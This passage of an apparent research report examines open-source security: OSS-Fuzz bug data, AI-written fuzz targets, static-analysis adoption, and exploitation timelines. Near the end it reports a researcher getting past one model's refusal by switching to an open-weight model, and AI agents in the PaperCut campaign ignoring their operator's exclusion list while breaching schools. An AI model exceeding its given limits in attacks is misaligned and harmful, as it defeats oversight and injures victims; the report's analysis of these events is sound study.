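That 90% excludes unfixed bugs. When the researchers gathered their data, 22% of the bugs were still open, half of them for more than 437 days. Counting all the reports, maintainers fixed about 71% within 90 days, well below the 96.9% for Project Zero's reports. Flakiness accounts for much of the difference. Maintainers left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed but only 12% of those they could reproduce. They fixed the most dangerous kind of fault, in which a program writes outside its own memory, in a median of 2.8 days.

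Most of these bugs are of little use to attackers, and about half mainly crash the program or exhaust the machine's resources. But even the serious ones rarely appear in CVE records. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the 23,907 bugs to a CVE record, so counting those records misses nearly all of OSS-Fuzz's output. They suggest that developers without a security background may not know why the records matter or may not want to go through the process.

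Two years later, Keller and colleagues published a very different figure for the life of a bug. They started from 44,102 issues in 562 projects and searched each project's history for the change that fixed the bug, then for the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. By this measure, the median bug lived for 324 days. After OSS-Fuzz detected a bug, the median time to a fix was 2 days, and 74.5% of bugs were fixed within a week.

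Ding and Le Goues found that bugs took 5 days to detect, while Keller and colleagues found that they lived for 324, because the two studies dated the bugs' origins differently. Ding and Le Goues relied on ClusterFuzz's estimate of when a bug came in, and ClusterFuzz can look back only through versions it can build and test, so old bugs look newer than they are. Keller and colleagues used the full history of the code, and 47% of the bugs they could trace were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. The 5 days are a fair guide to how soon a working fuzzer catches a new mistake, and the 324 days to how long mistakes had been in the code. The gap between the two repair times is smaller and comes from how each study defined the end of a repair. Ding and Le Goues counted until ClusterFuzz confirmed the fix, while Keller and colleagues counted until a developer wrote it, which might be days before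 it reached the version under test.

The 324-day figure rests on 8,048 usable lifespans, or 18% of the original issues. Keller and colleagues set aside 13,155 issues that were build failures or had no details of a fix, and could match only 10,129 of the rest to a single fix. Both medians exclude issues without an identifiable fix, so the 2 days, like the 5.3, describe only bugs that somebody repaired. The tool that finds the original mistake is also sometimes wrong, especially when a fix hides a problem instead of removing it. OSS-Fuzz had marked only 21% of the bugs as security-related, so both medians mostly describe ordinary faults.

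Even with those reservations, nearly all of a typical bug's life passed before any defender knew about it. Fuzzing shortened that period, but it remained long. For comparison, Keller and colleagues cite an earlier study of software in general that found a median of 438 days for security bugs.

Kato and colleagues tried to speed up detection by using each day's code changes and coverage to predict when a project had probably acquired a new vulnerability, then scheduling extra fuzzing for those days. In a simulation on 15 projects, their best strategy used about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that made no predictions. That would save Google some computing time but would not help projects that have no fuzz targets.

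### Why enrolled projects are a favourable sample

We can't expect the maintainer of an arbitrary compression library to fix a bug in 2 days. A project gets into OSS-Fuzz because somebody cared enough about its security to write the fuzz targets, and the fuzzing stays useful because somebody reads the reports. Under-resourced projects tend to lack people to do either. Shirai and colleagues say in their 2025 study that the enrolled projects are high-profile and probably have stricter testing and code review than most. Several have salaried developers, including Kubernetes and TensorFlow, which both came out of Google. The counts in the table don't separate these from projects that a volunteer runs alone.

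The studies narrow their samples further. Shirai and colleagues limited their coverage analysis to the 878 projects with at least a year of measurements, and Keller and colleagues describe all 562 of their projects as active and growing. A project whose maintainers had stopped answering email would have been unlikely to get into either sample.

The workload was also light. In the 2025 study, OSS-Fuzz found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. The rate was under 5% by the 26th session and then settled at a median of about 2.2%. With one session a day, a project would get a new report on roughly eight days a year. The invented project in the last section received ten reports a week, or about five hundred a year. A maintainer who copes well with eight a year may not cope with that many, so the 2-day median is weak evidence of how the same people would handle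 a flood of reports from AI models. On a smaller scale, Ding and Le Goues did find that bugs tended to arrive in bursts after quiet spells, and they warned that a sudden pile of reports could overwhelm developers.

The 36% figure is worrying for projects outside the service. So many projects failed on the first attempt because they already had bugs that any fuzzer would have found quickly, and enrolled projects are the better-maintained ones. Critical projects that never joined are probably in worse condition, and attackers can run fuzzers on them.

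An enrolled project's fuzzing can also deteriorate without anybody noticing. Kato and colleagues cite an estimate that 9.41% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail, and OSS-Fuzz cannot test a version that does not build. Görz and colleagues followed 342 C and C++ projects and found that harnesses nobody updated held up surprisingly well on average, although about 5% of fuzz targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. A 2025 study by Shirai and colleagues found that the fuzzers for the encryption library Mbed TLS kept running about the same number of lines while the code grew, so the covered share slowly fell. In 2024, reviewers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, discovered that its developers had drastically cut its fuzzing coverage by accident and had not noticed. The xz project was also enrolled in OSS-Fuzz when Jia Tan redirected its bug reports.

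### Fuzz targets written by AI

If projects lack people to write fuzz targets, a language model might write them instead. In August 2023 Google began using one to draft targets and correct them until they compiled. By January 2024 the model had produced targets that reached new code in 160 projects, but it produced no working targets for many others.

Google then gave the model more information about each project, such as its existing tests and function definitions, and let it work more like a developer. The model wrote a target, ran it, fixed its own mistakes, ran it for longer and examined any crashes to find the cause. By November 2024, Google reported, the generated targets had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects. Those projects were a little over half of the 510 C and C++ projects that Görz and colleagues counted in OSS-Fuzz at about the same time.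 In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The model did not yet write fixes, and Google later built a separate system, CodeMender, to do that.

The new targets found 26 vulnerabilities in software that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades, since well before Heartbleed was disclosed in 2014. Google thinks the existing, human-written targets could not have found it. Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL, which by then had much more money than in 2014, released a fix 30 days later, on 16 October. In another project, cJSON, the model found a flaw in a function that already had a human-written target. Coverage shows only that a line has run, and the same line can work on one input and fail on another.

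The speed matters more for forecasting adoption than the 26 flaws do. AI-written targets spread from no projects to 272 in 15 months, while OSS-Fuzz needed more than three years to enrol that many. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because Google was adding targets to projects that had already done the hard part of enrolling and agreed to receive reports. Still, Google could write the new targets without waiting for maintainers to find time, and a defensive tool that needs no work from maintainers at the start should spread faster than one that needs days of it. Maintainers' work comes later, when the reports arrive. Zhang and colleagues, citing another group's data, note that the number of unpatched vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects was already growing.

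### A fuzzer against an AI bug finder

AI models can also look for flaws by reading code, without a fuzzer. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared the two approaches for Project Zero on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The comparison was between Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and Big Sleep, a Google system in which a language model reviews each day's changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both ran in regular service from April to September 2026 and reported through ClusterFuzz.

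The winner depends on what one counts:

| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Those that were not duplicates or intended behaviour and led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's lead disappears in the middle row because its early reports included many configuration problems with little bearing on security. Fuzzilli's total shrinks in the last row because it often reported the same flaw more than once with slightly different crash details, and ClusterFuzz did not recognise the repeats. About one in five of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports ended in a fix, against nearly half for Big Sleep. V8's developers are paid to sort through the rest. For a volunteer, the share of reports that lead to a fix could matter more than the final totals of 37 and 45.

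Groß put the overlap between the two sets of flaws at 25%, based on the bug tracker. That method tends to underestimate the overlap, probably because developers fix a flaw that one tool reports before the other finds it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. Groß recommends using both approaches, since by either estimate many flaws could be found by only one of them. The comparison does not cover cost. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not yet done so for Big Sleep, so comparing their cost per flaw would not mean much.

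V8 is a hard test for an AI system because Google has fuzzed it for years with a purpose-built tool. A volunteer's library with a couple of general fuzz targets gets much weaker fuzzing, and a model that can read code probably has a larger advantage there. Even a well-fuzzed volunteer project can have flaws that only such a model finds. SQLite, a small database engine used in a vast number of programs, was among the first projects to join OSS-Fuzz, which had found eight vulnerabilities in it by May 2017. In late 2024 Big Sleep found another that attackers could have exploited. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, Google's researchers could not find it again by fuzzing, even though they knew it was there.

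## How fast static analysis and other free security tools spread

Static analysis means searching source code for faults without running it, and programmers had tools for this long before language models could read code. Several good analysers are free for open-source projects, as are tools that watch for outdated components, find leaked passwords or let outsiders report flaws privately. These tools provide a second set of real adoption figures, after those for OSS-Fuzz.

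### How an analyser reads code

An analyser traces the paths a program could take when it runs, works out what each variable might hold along each path, and checks the paths against a list of known mistakes. Coverity (2011), a company that sells an analyser, gives an example involving a pointer, a variable that holds a location in memory. If a number x is zero, the program gives the pointer a usable location. Otherwise it sets the pointer to null, meaning that it points nowhere. A few lines later, the program reads the memory at the pointer's location if x is not zero. The analyser follows the path where x is not zero, finds that the pointer is null at the read, and reports a fault.

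If the second test is reversed, so that the program reads the memory only when x is zero, the code is safe. But an analyser that no longer tracks the first test when it reaches the second will still find a path from the null value to the read and raise a false alarm. Real programs contain thousands of such conditions, often spread over many files, and no analyser can keep track of them all. An analyser's designers therefore have to decide how many doubtful cases to report. Reporting more gives users more false alarms, while reporting fewer misses more real flaws.

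Even a correct report can be hard to check. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a fault that Infer, the company's analyser, found in OpenSSL. The fault involved a null value that came from several function calls away, and the explanation had 61 steps. A maintainer can check a fuzzer's report by running the failing input, but checking this one meant following Infer's reasoning. OpenSSL's developers fixed the fault, along with the 14 others that Facebook reported.

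### What a 2% false-alarm rate costs a volunteer

Suppose a library has 10,000 places where a certain mistake could occur, and 20 of them contain it. An analyser catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,980 safe places, or about 200. The maintainer gets about 218 warnings, of which 18, or 8%, are real. At 15 minutes each, they take 54.5 hours to check, so a volunteer with five hours a week would spend all of that time on them for about 11 weeks.

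If the volunteer fixes all 18 real faults, the analyser's second run lists 200 warnings, all false. Andy Chou, a co-founder of Coverity, described this problem in 2005, and Reid (2020) summarises possible remedies in *False positives over time*. One is to mark each false alarm so that it does not come back, but somebody has to check the alarm first.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says that at least 90% of the warnings the company shows programmers during code review should point to a real issue. To meet that standard here, the analyser could raise only two false alarms in 9,980 safe places, a rate of about 0.02% rather than 2%. Google's standard is also stricter than mine because it counts a correct warning as a false alarm if the programmer did nothing about it.

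### Counting the projects that turned them on

In 2006, Coverity offered its analyser to open-source projects through Coverity Scan, which posted the results in an online database. Guo and Engler, in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, followed one large participant, the Linux kernel, until December 2007. Its developers triaged 61% of 2,125 reports. In the first scan they triaged 72% of the reports from the two kinds of check with the most false alarms, but in later scans they triaged 37% and 41% of them. They triaged 71% of the reports about files less than two years old and 54% of those about older files. These figures show how one well-staffed project used the reports, but don't measure how many projects signed up.

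Most of the later tools belong to GitHub, the largest host of open-source code:

- CodeQL, the analyser behind GitHub's code scanning service, checks proposed changes.
- Dependabot, as *SoK* (2024) describes it, alerts a project that uses a component with a known flaw and proposes an update to the lowest fixed version.
- Secret scanning looks for passwords and access keys that somebody has left in the code.
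- Private vulnerability reporting adds a form through which a stranger can report a flaw without making it public.

Scorecard, a program that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched in November 2020, can be used to measure some of this adoption. It scores a project's GitHub repository on up to 18 security practices, each from 0 to 10. Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022), in *OpenSSF Scorecard*, collected scores for packages in npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python. They could not get the static analysis score because the Scorecard team had dropped that check from the weekly run, as it made too many requests to GitHub. Ayala and Garcia (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories*, looked for CodeQL directly in the 60 repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks) in each of ten languages. *Investigating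 Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) provides the figures for private reporting.

| Tool | Date | Projects counted | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | December 2022 | 600 popular repositories | 13.5% |
| Dependabot or Renovate, a similar tool | May 2022 | 832,422 npm packages | 5.5% |
| Dependabot or Renovate | May 2022 | 191,483 PyPI packages | 2.9% |
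| Private reporting | about 2023–24 | 1,982 projects with published security advisories | 23.1% |
| Private reporting | about 2023–24 | 707 projects with reports from schemes that pay for flaws | 29.0% |

The CodeQL average covers a wide range, from 35% of the Go repositories to one in 60 of the Kotlin repositories, and it doesn't count projects that use a different analyser. It is still low compared with the uptake of GitHub's workflows, the general automation system on which CodeQL runs. GitHub introduced workflows in 2019, and by December 2022 Ayala and Garcia found them in 57% of 2,040 popular repositories. Most of these maintainers already used workflows but had not turned on CodeQL. A likely reason is that ordinary workflows automate chores such as testing, while an analyser gives maintainers new ones.

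The npm and PyPI shares are low partly because the registries are full of abandoned packages. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) found that only 13.3% of 146,951 npm packages that at least one other package depends on scored above zero for maintenance. If only maintained packages could adopt an update tool, the 5.5% might be as much as 40% of them. That is an upper limit, since the two studies cover different sets of packages and some inactive packages may have switched the tool on years ago.

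Adoption also varies with popularity. Ayala and Garcia found a security policy, a file that explains how to report a flaw, in 19% of the 4,900 repositories with the most stars but in 7% of about 173,000 repositories. Low-level libraries like xz get few stars relative to their importance, so the CodeQL figure probably overstates adoption among them.

Repositories adopted private vulnerability reporting quickly. GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* reported in April 2023, five months after the trial version appeared, that more than 180,000 repositories had enabled it and received more than 1,000 reports, roughly one per 180 repositories. The later shares of 23.1% and 29.0% come from projects that had already dealt with reported flaws, so they are probably higher than the share among all projects.

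### Why maintainers leave them off

*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 80 maintainers who had each handled at least one published vulnerability, and interviewed 22 of them. When asked what kept them from using GitHub's security features, 33 cited lack of awareness, 26 said the features were too complex and 23 thought them unnecessary, often because they did not consider their project important. In a separate question about problems with the features, 24 complained of noise, and one had given up a project partly because of it.

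Some maintainers had practical reasons for leaving GitHub's private reporting form off. When a maintainer accepts a private report, GitHub provides a private copy of the code for writing the fix, but the project's automatic tests did not run there, so maintainers had to test by hand or keep a second private copy elsewhere. Also, 50 of the 80 already took reports by email or mailing list, so a project with the form switched off may still have a private channel.

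Dislike of static analysis tools explains less of why developers don't use them. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) is based on interviews with 20 developers, all of whom thought static analysis was beneficial. False alarms were among the reasons they gave for not using it.

Maintainers still have work to do after a Dependabot alert. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey of 308 security practitioners, in which 83% were worried about the volume of component updates and 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reason for delaying a fix was fear of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). The summary's writer runs ActiveState, which co-sponsored the survey, but it is plausible that a volunteer with few tests would fear breaking something.

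### The same analyser at night and in code review

Facebook first ran Infer once a night over its entire Android codebase, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to suitable developers. The team estimated that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, yet developers fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, usually within about 15 minutes, and the fix rate rose to more than 70%.

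Developers gave two explanations. The nightly report interrupted them while they were thinking about something else, whereas in code review they already had the relevant code in mind. The report also often concerned code written by somebody else, who may have left the company.

Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, an analyser for Java. A dashboard of nightly results, introduced in 2006, was little used. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings and fixed 640 of them, or 16%. An early attempt to show the warnings in code review also failed, partly because false alarms had made engineers distrust the tool. Its successor switches off any check that reviewers reject too often. By January 2018 reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times.

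Infer's nightly and code-review results are not directly comparable, because the nightly list covered faults already in the app, while in code review Infer reported only those that a change introduced. Old faults that have survived testing and daily use tend to matter less. In a Google survey, developers said 74% of the problems caught at compile time (when the computer turns source code into a runnable program) were real, compared with 21% of those found in code already checked in. Timing probably explains part of the jump from near zero to 70%, with the age of the faults explaining the rest.

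This is discouraging for under-resourced projects. A mature library changes rarely, so an analyser that comments only on changes checks little of its code, and the flaws that attackers look for may be decades old. Many projects also have no code review in which the analyser's comments could appear. Zahan and Williams found no sign of code review in about three-quarters of the npm packages they studied. Somebody has to go through the old code in bulk, the approach that failed at both companies.

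### Available, free, on by default, required

Free availability alone did little to spread FindBugs at Google, where only a few engineers still ran it in 2018, by typing a command. It does not seem to do much more among volunteers, who still have to spend time on the tools. Every share in the table above, from 2.9% to 29.0%, is for a tool that public projects can use for free.

Defaults have a stronger effect. GitHub ships private reporting switched off, and 76.1% of the 2,581 projects in the 2025 study left it off. The study recommends switching it on everywhere and letting projects with their own arrangements opt out. GitHub has taken a similar approach to secret scanning since early 2024, blocking recognisable keys from entering public repositories by default, so coverage no longer depends on maintainers finding the setting.

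But coverage is a poor measure of a tool that is on by default. Infer's nightly run covered all of Facebook's Android code and led to almost no fixes. A reporting form that is on by default would count as 100% uptake even if nobody read it. Zahan and Williams also found that among small, old projects with few contributors, those with higher Scorecard scores tended to replace vulnerable components more slowly. They suggest that the practices add work. The study matched similar projects, so other differences between them could still explain the result.

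Tools come closest to universal use when they are required. Google's engineers ignored compiler warnings, so the company fixed every existing case of a mistake across its code and then made the compiler reject any new ones. It does this only for checks that never reject correct code and, where possible, come with an automatic fix. A volunteer project has nobody to fix the existing cases first.

Package registries control who publishes, so they can make security measures mandatory. In 2022 npm began to require two-factor login, a password plus a second proof of identity, from maintainers of its most-used packages. The rule makes accounts harder to steal, but it does not find flaws in code, and it would not have stopped Jia Tan, who used their own account.

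### Years to reach a tenth, a quarter and half

Each study measures adoption on one date, so it can show only whether a tool had reached a given share by then. The table measures time from GitHub's general release of code scanning in September 2020, its purchase of Dependabot in May 2019 and the trial version of private reporting in November 2022. Blank cells have no usable count. A reasonable starting guess is that a new tool that is free but off by default will take two years to reach 10% of popular projects, and longer to reach that share of little-known ones.

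| Tool and projects counted | Years to 10% | Years to 25% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, popular repositories in ten languages | at most 2.2 | more than 2.2 | more than 2.2 |
| CodeQL, popular Go repositories only | at most 2.2 | at most 2.2 | more than 2.2 |
| Dependabot or Renovate, npm and PyPI packages | more than 3 | more than 3 | more than 3 |
| Private reporting, projects with past flaw reports | at most 2.2 | more than 1 | more than 1 |
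| Coverity Scan | | | |
| Secret scanning | | | |

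## Measuring how quickly attackers gain new capability

Researchers could count the projects that joined OSS-Fuzz or turned on CodeQL because the records are public. Attackers' progress has no similar public record, so a forecaster has to infer it from how soon the first attack follows a fix, how many flaws attackers use in a year, and how long an ability takes to spread from AI models that a few organisations control to models that anyone can download.

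### Time to exploit since 2018

The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. For each flaw with a known attack, Mandiant subtracts the date of the fix from the date of the first attack. Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*, gives the averages up to early 2021. *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (Help Net Security) gives the averages for 2021 to 2023, and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) gives the two latest averages.

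Mandiant's series stops at 2025. Two other security companies, Rapid7 and VulnCheck, also publish times, but they measure between different events. Rapid7 measures how long a flaw takes to reach CISA's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck keeps a similar but larger catalogue, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's CVE record to the first evidence of an attack.

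| Period | Mandiant: mean days from fix to first attack | Rapid7: median days to CISA's list | VulnCheck: median days from CVE record to first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | | |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 | | |
| 2021–22 | 32 | | |
| 2023 | 5 | | |
| 2024 | −1 | 8.5 | |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 5 | 120 |
| First half of 2026 | | | 80 |

Estimates of the time to exploit in 2025 were −7, 5 or 120 days, depending on the source. Rapid7's median of 5 days and VulnCheck's figure of 120 probably differ because they cover different flaws. VulnCheck includes every flaw added to its catalogue in the period, even old ones that attackers have only recently begun to exploit, while Rapid7 concentrates on severe, recently disclosed flaws. Rapid7's mean for 2025 was 28.5 days, well above its median, because a few slow cases pull it up. Anyone forecasting "time to exploit" should first check which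 source and measure will be used to judge the forecast.

All three series fall, and their agreement is better evidence than any single figure. Rapid7's data for later in 2026 show the same trend. In October, Rapid7 put the average for high-severity flaws at three days. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter result.

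VulnCheck's measured time to exploit may soon shrink because CVE records are taking longer to come out. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said that GitHub used to take two or three days to assign a CVE number and now takes three or four weeks (Willison, 2026). If records come out three weeks late, the measured time shrinks by three weeks even if attackers work no faster.

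### How an average turns negative

Mandiant's average time to exploit can fall below zero because it includes zero-days. If attackers first use a flaw ten days before its fix, its time to exploit is −10 days. In 2023, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied (70%) were zero-days.

Suppose, with invented times, that attackers used the zero-days an average of 10 days before the fix and the n-days 40 days after it. The average is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 40 = 5 days, the same as the real figure for 2023. Any of these changes would bring it down to −7:

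- Attackers start using n-days on the day of the fix, so the 40 becomes 0.
- Zero-day attacks run for 27 days before the fix, not 10.
- Zero-days rise from 70% of exploited flaws to 94%.

Only the first change means that attackers have got faster at using published fixes. The second could result from software companies taking longer to notice attacks or to write fixes. The remedies also differ, because installing updates sooner helps only against n-days. Kutscher, in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the average of −7 to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists. That is true of the flaws in the sample, most of which were zero-days, but we can't tell from the average which of the changes produced it.

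The average could even rise while attackers speed up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the first eight months of the year and attributes the growth in exploitation to quick attacks with high-risk exploits, not to a surge in new zero-days. In the example, suppose that attackers now use n-days on the day of the fix, and that n-days grow from 30% to 50% of the total. The average rises from −7 to −5, although no attacker has slowed down. VulnCheck's figures may already show a similar effect. The share of exploited flaws with an attack on or before the day of the CVE record fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, even as the median time dropped by 40 days.

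### The flaws that never enter the average

Time to exploit covers only the flaws that attackers exploit, and they don't exploit most flaws. At the rate VulnCheck found for the first half of 2026, about 13 in every 1,000 new flaws have a known attack. If 23.4% of those attacks came on or before the day of the CVE record, about three in every 1,000 new flaws were attacked that early. Applying Mandiant's figure of −7 days to an arbitrary flaw in a compression library would greatly overstate the danger.

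Publicity is a weak predictor of which flaws attackers will use. Among flaws disclosed in 2023, Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of those with a public exploit or demonstration, or on 58% of those covered in the news. How hard a flaw was to use and what an attacker stood to gain seemed to matter more. Attackers quickly automated attacks on a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plug-in, but took much longer to exploit a difficult one in a Fortinet network device, even though that flaw had attracted immediate attention. AI mostly affects the difficulty, and if it makes hard flaws easier to use, more of the 987 flaws that attackers now ignore may be worth their time.

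The records also depend on what people detect and disclose. Victims often don't disclose the date of the first attack, or give only a month or quarter, so Mandiant calls its figures conservative (CPO Magazine, *Mandiant*). Google counts a zero-day only after someone has detected and disclosed it. Every zero-day in the 2025 count in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) already had a fix, so the count left out any flaw that attackers were still using in secret. Charrier and colleagues suspect that attackers have become better at hiding their use of browser flaws in particular.

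The newest figure in any series tends to err in the other direction, making attackers look too fast at first, because slow cases turn up later. For example, a flaw published in December enters a report written in March only if attackers used it within three months. Mandiant found that attackers had begun using nearly all of 2023's exploited n-days within six months, which suggests waiting at least that long before trusting a year's figure.

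Counts of exploited flaws avoid some of these problems and have changed much less than the averages. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Rapid7's count of severe, newly disclosed flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025, but much of that increase probably comes from better record-keeping, since Mandiant had already found 138 exploited flaws for 2023.

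According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, attackers had used 141 of the year's newly disclosed flaws by the end of August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Monthly disclosures of all flaws more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, so attackers also had many more flaws to choose from.

Few of these flaws are in the kind of library a volunteer maintains. The three that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. VulnCheck's largest category was content management systems, with 163 of the 495 exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026. That category is more relevant here because small teams write many of the plug-ins.

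### What a fix or a rumour gives away

When a maintainer fixes a flaw in open-source code, the changed lines are public, so an attacker can compare the two versions to locate the flaw instead of searching the whole program. The attacker still has to work out details such as which inputs reach the faulty line and what the fault allows, but AI models can now do much of this work. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI compare versions and read advisories than to discover new zero-days.

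Even without the changed lines, an attacker can learn from a hint that a search is worthwhile. Suppose, hypothetically, that having a model read a whole library costs $500 and finds a usable flaw one time in 20, for an average of $10,000 per flaw. A remark that one file mishandles a certain kind of input might cut the cost of reading to $10 and raise the chance of success to one in two, for an average of $20 per flaw.

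Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, argued in August 2026 that this has broken the embargo, the period when those who know of a flaw keep quiet while maintainers prepare a release. In Madhavapeddy's experience, attempts to exploit a flaw normally began a few days after a project shared a fix for discussion, so a release within a week or two was reasonable. This time, a website was receiving probes for the flaw within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated tools were monitoring public code repositories.

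Madhavapeddy then tried the attacker's side. Claude Fable, a public Anthropic model with safeguards against such work, refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek found the flaw from a rough idea of the problem, before the public fix was available. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough.

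The ten-minute probe may have been a coincidence, because scanners try common tricks on websites all day. The experiment is better evidence, although an expert on the code was running it and it's one person's report about one group of projects. But Madhavapeddy's conclusion fits other events of 2026, such as the leak of two PHP flaws in October before their fix was ready.

By the race formula, an attacker has a 3.4% chance of finding a flaw during a seven-day embargo at the highest rediscovery rate in the earlier table, 1.8 a year. If a public hint gives attackers a 50% chance of finding it each day, the chance over seven days rises to 99%. Shortening the embargo to one day would still leave a 50% chance.

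Embargoes are less at risk when work on the fix stays private. The OpenSSL team had a fix ready before it published anything about Heartbleed, and a team that does the same today gives attackers nothing to study until the release. Small projects find this harder. They often discuss changes in public because they have nowhere else to do it, and volunteers also had a reason to test in public, where attackers may be watching, because GitHub's private copies didn't run automatic tests. Embargoes also become harder to keep as more people learn about the flaw.

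InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's remedy as faster patches and releases, which would be hard for the projects with the least time.

### Attacks in the wild

In May 2026 Google reported that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believed AI had helped develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). A criminal group planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the tool's developers, who released a fix, and the attackers' own errors probably also hindered the plan.

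One case shows that criminals have reached this point, but not how many have. Google's statement is about the exploit, so it is unclear whether AI found the flaw or only helped to use it. The case is still relevant here because the target was open-source software. A defender found the attack before the criminals could carry it out, which a small project could not have done on its own.

The largest case on record used flaws that were already public. At the end of August 2026, one operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack PaperCut, a commercial program that schools and offices use to manage printing. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, retells how the agents built a test system, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and obtained a list of targets. They went from an empty workspace to the first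 real break-in in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, published the original account, *Agents Gone Wild*, which reports that AI agents breached 440 systems in 48 countries. The systems belonged to 395 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*), half of which were schools. The operator had given the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but they did not follow it.

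A skilled person could have attacked PaperCut within four days without AI, so the campaign doesn't prove a new kind of attack. It does show that one person did a team's work with a cheap open-weight model. The victims, hundreds of schools, are also roughly those Murphy and Stone expected once attackers were no longer scarce.

According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

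That is reassuring for organisations that follow good practice, but not for the many that install updates late. The agency's account also doesn't distinguish a rise in AI-assisted attacks from investigators getting better at recognising them, and a "marked rise" gives forecasters no number to extrapolate.

Earlier evidence was less alarming. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that human and systemic failures still caused the vast majority of breaches. In October 2026 Rapid7 found that human operators were still behind most of the attacks it tracked, and that attackers' use of AI agents lagged behind the technology. Both findings are compatible with the NCSC's account, because the share of attacks that use AI can grow quickly and still be small.

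### Fourteen flaws out of 1,061

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, found that in the first half of 2026 attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concluded that, for now, the most capable models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

This doesn't contradict the NCSC, because Garrity's figure concerns who found a flaw and the NCSC's account concerns how attackers worked. An AI-run attack on a flaw that a person found, as the PaperCut flaw may have been, doesn't add to the 14. Attackers who use AI to find a zero-day don't report it, so the 1,061 consist almost entirely of flaws that friendly finders chose to disclose.

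Fourteen is also a small number. A count of 14 would still be reasonably likely if the true rate were 0.7% or 2.2%, so AI-found flaws could be half as attractive to attackers as other flaws or nearly twice as attractive. There is some reason to expect the higher end, because half of the AI-found flaws in Google's data allow remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine from a distance (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

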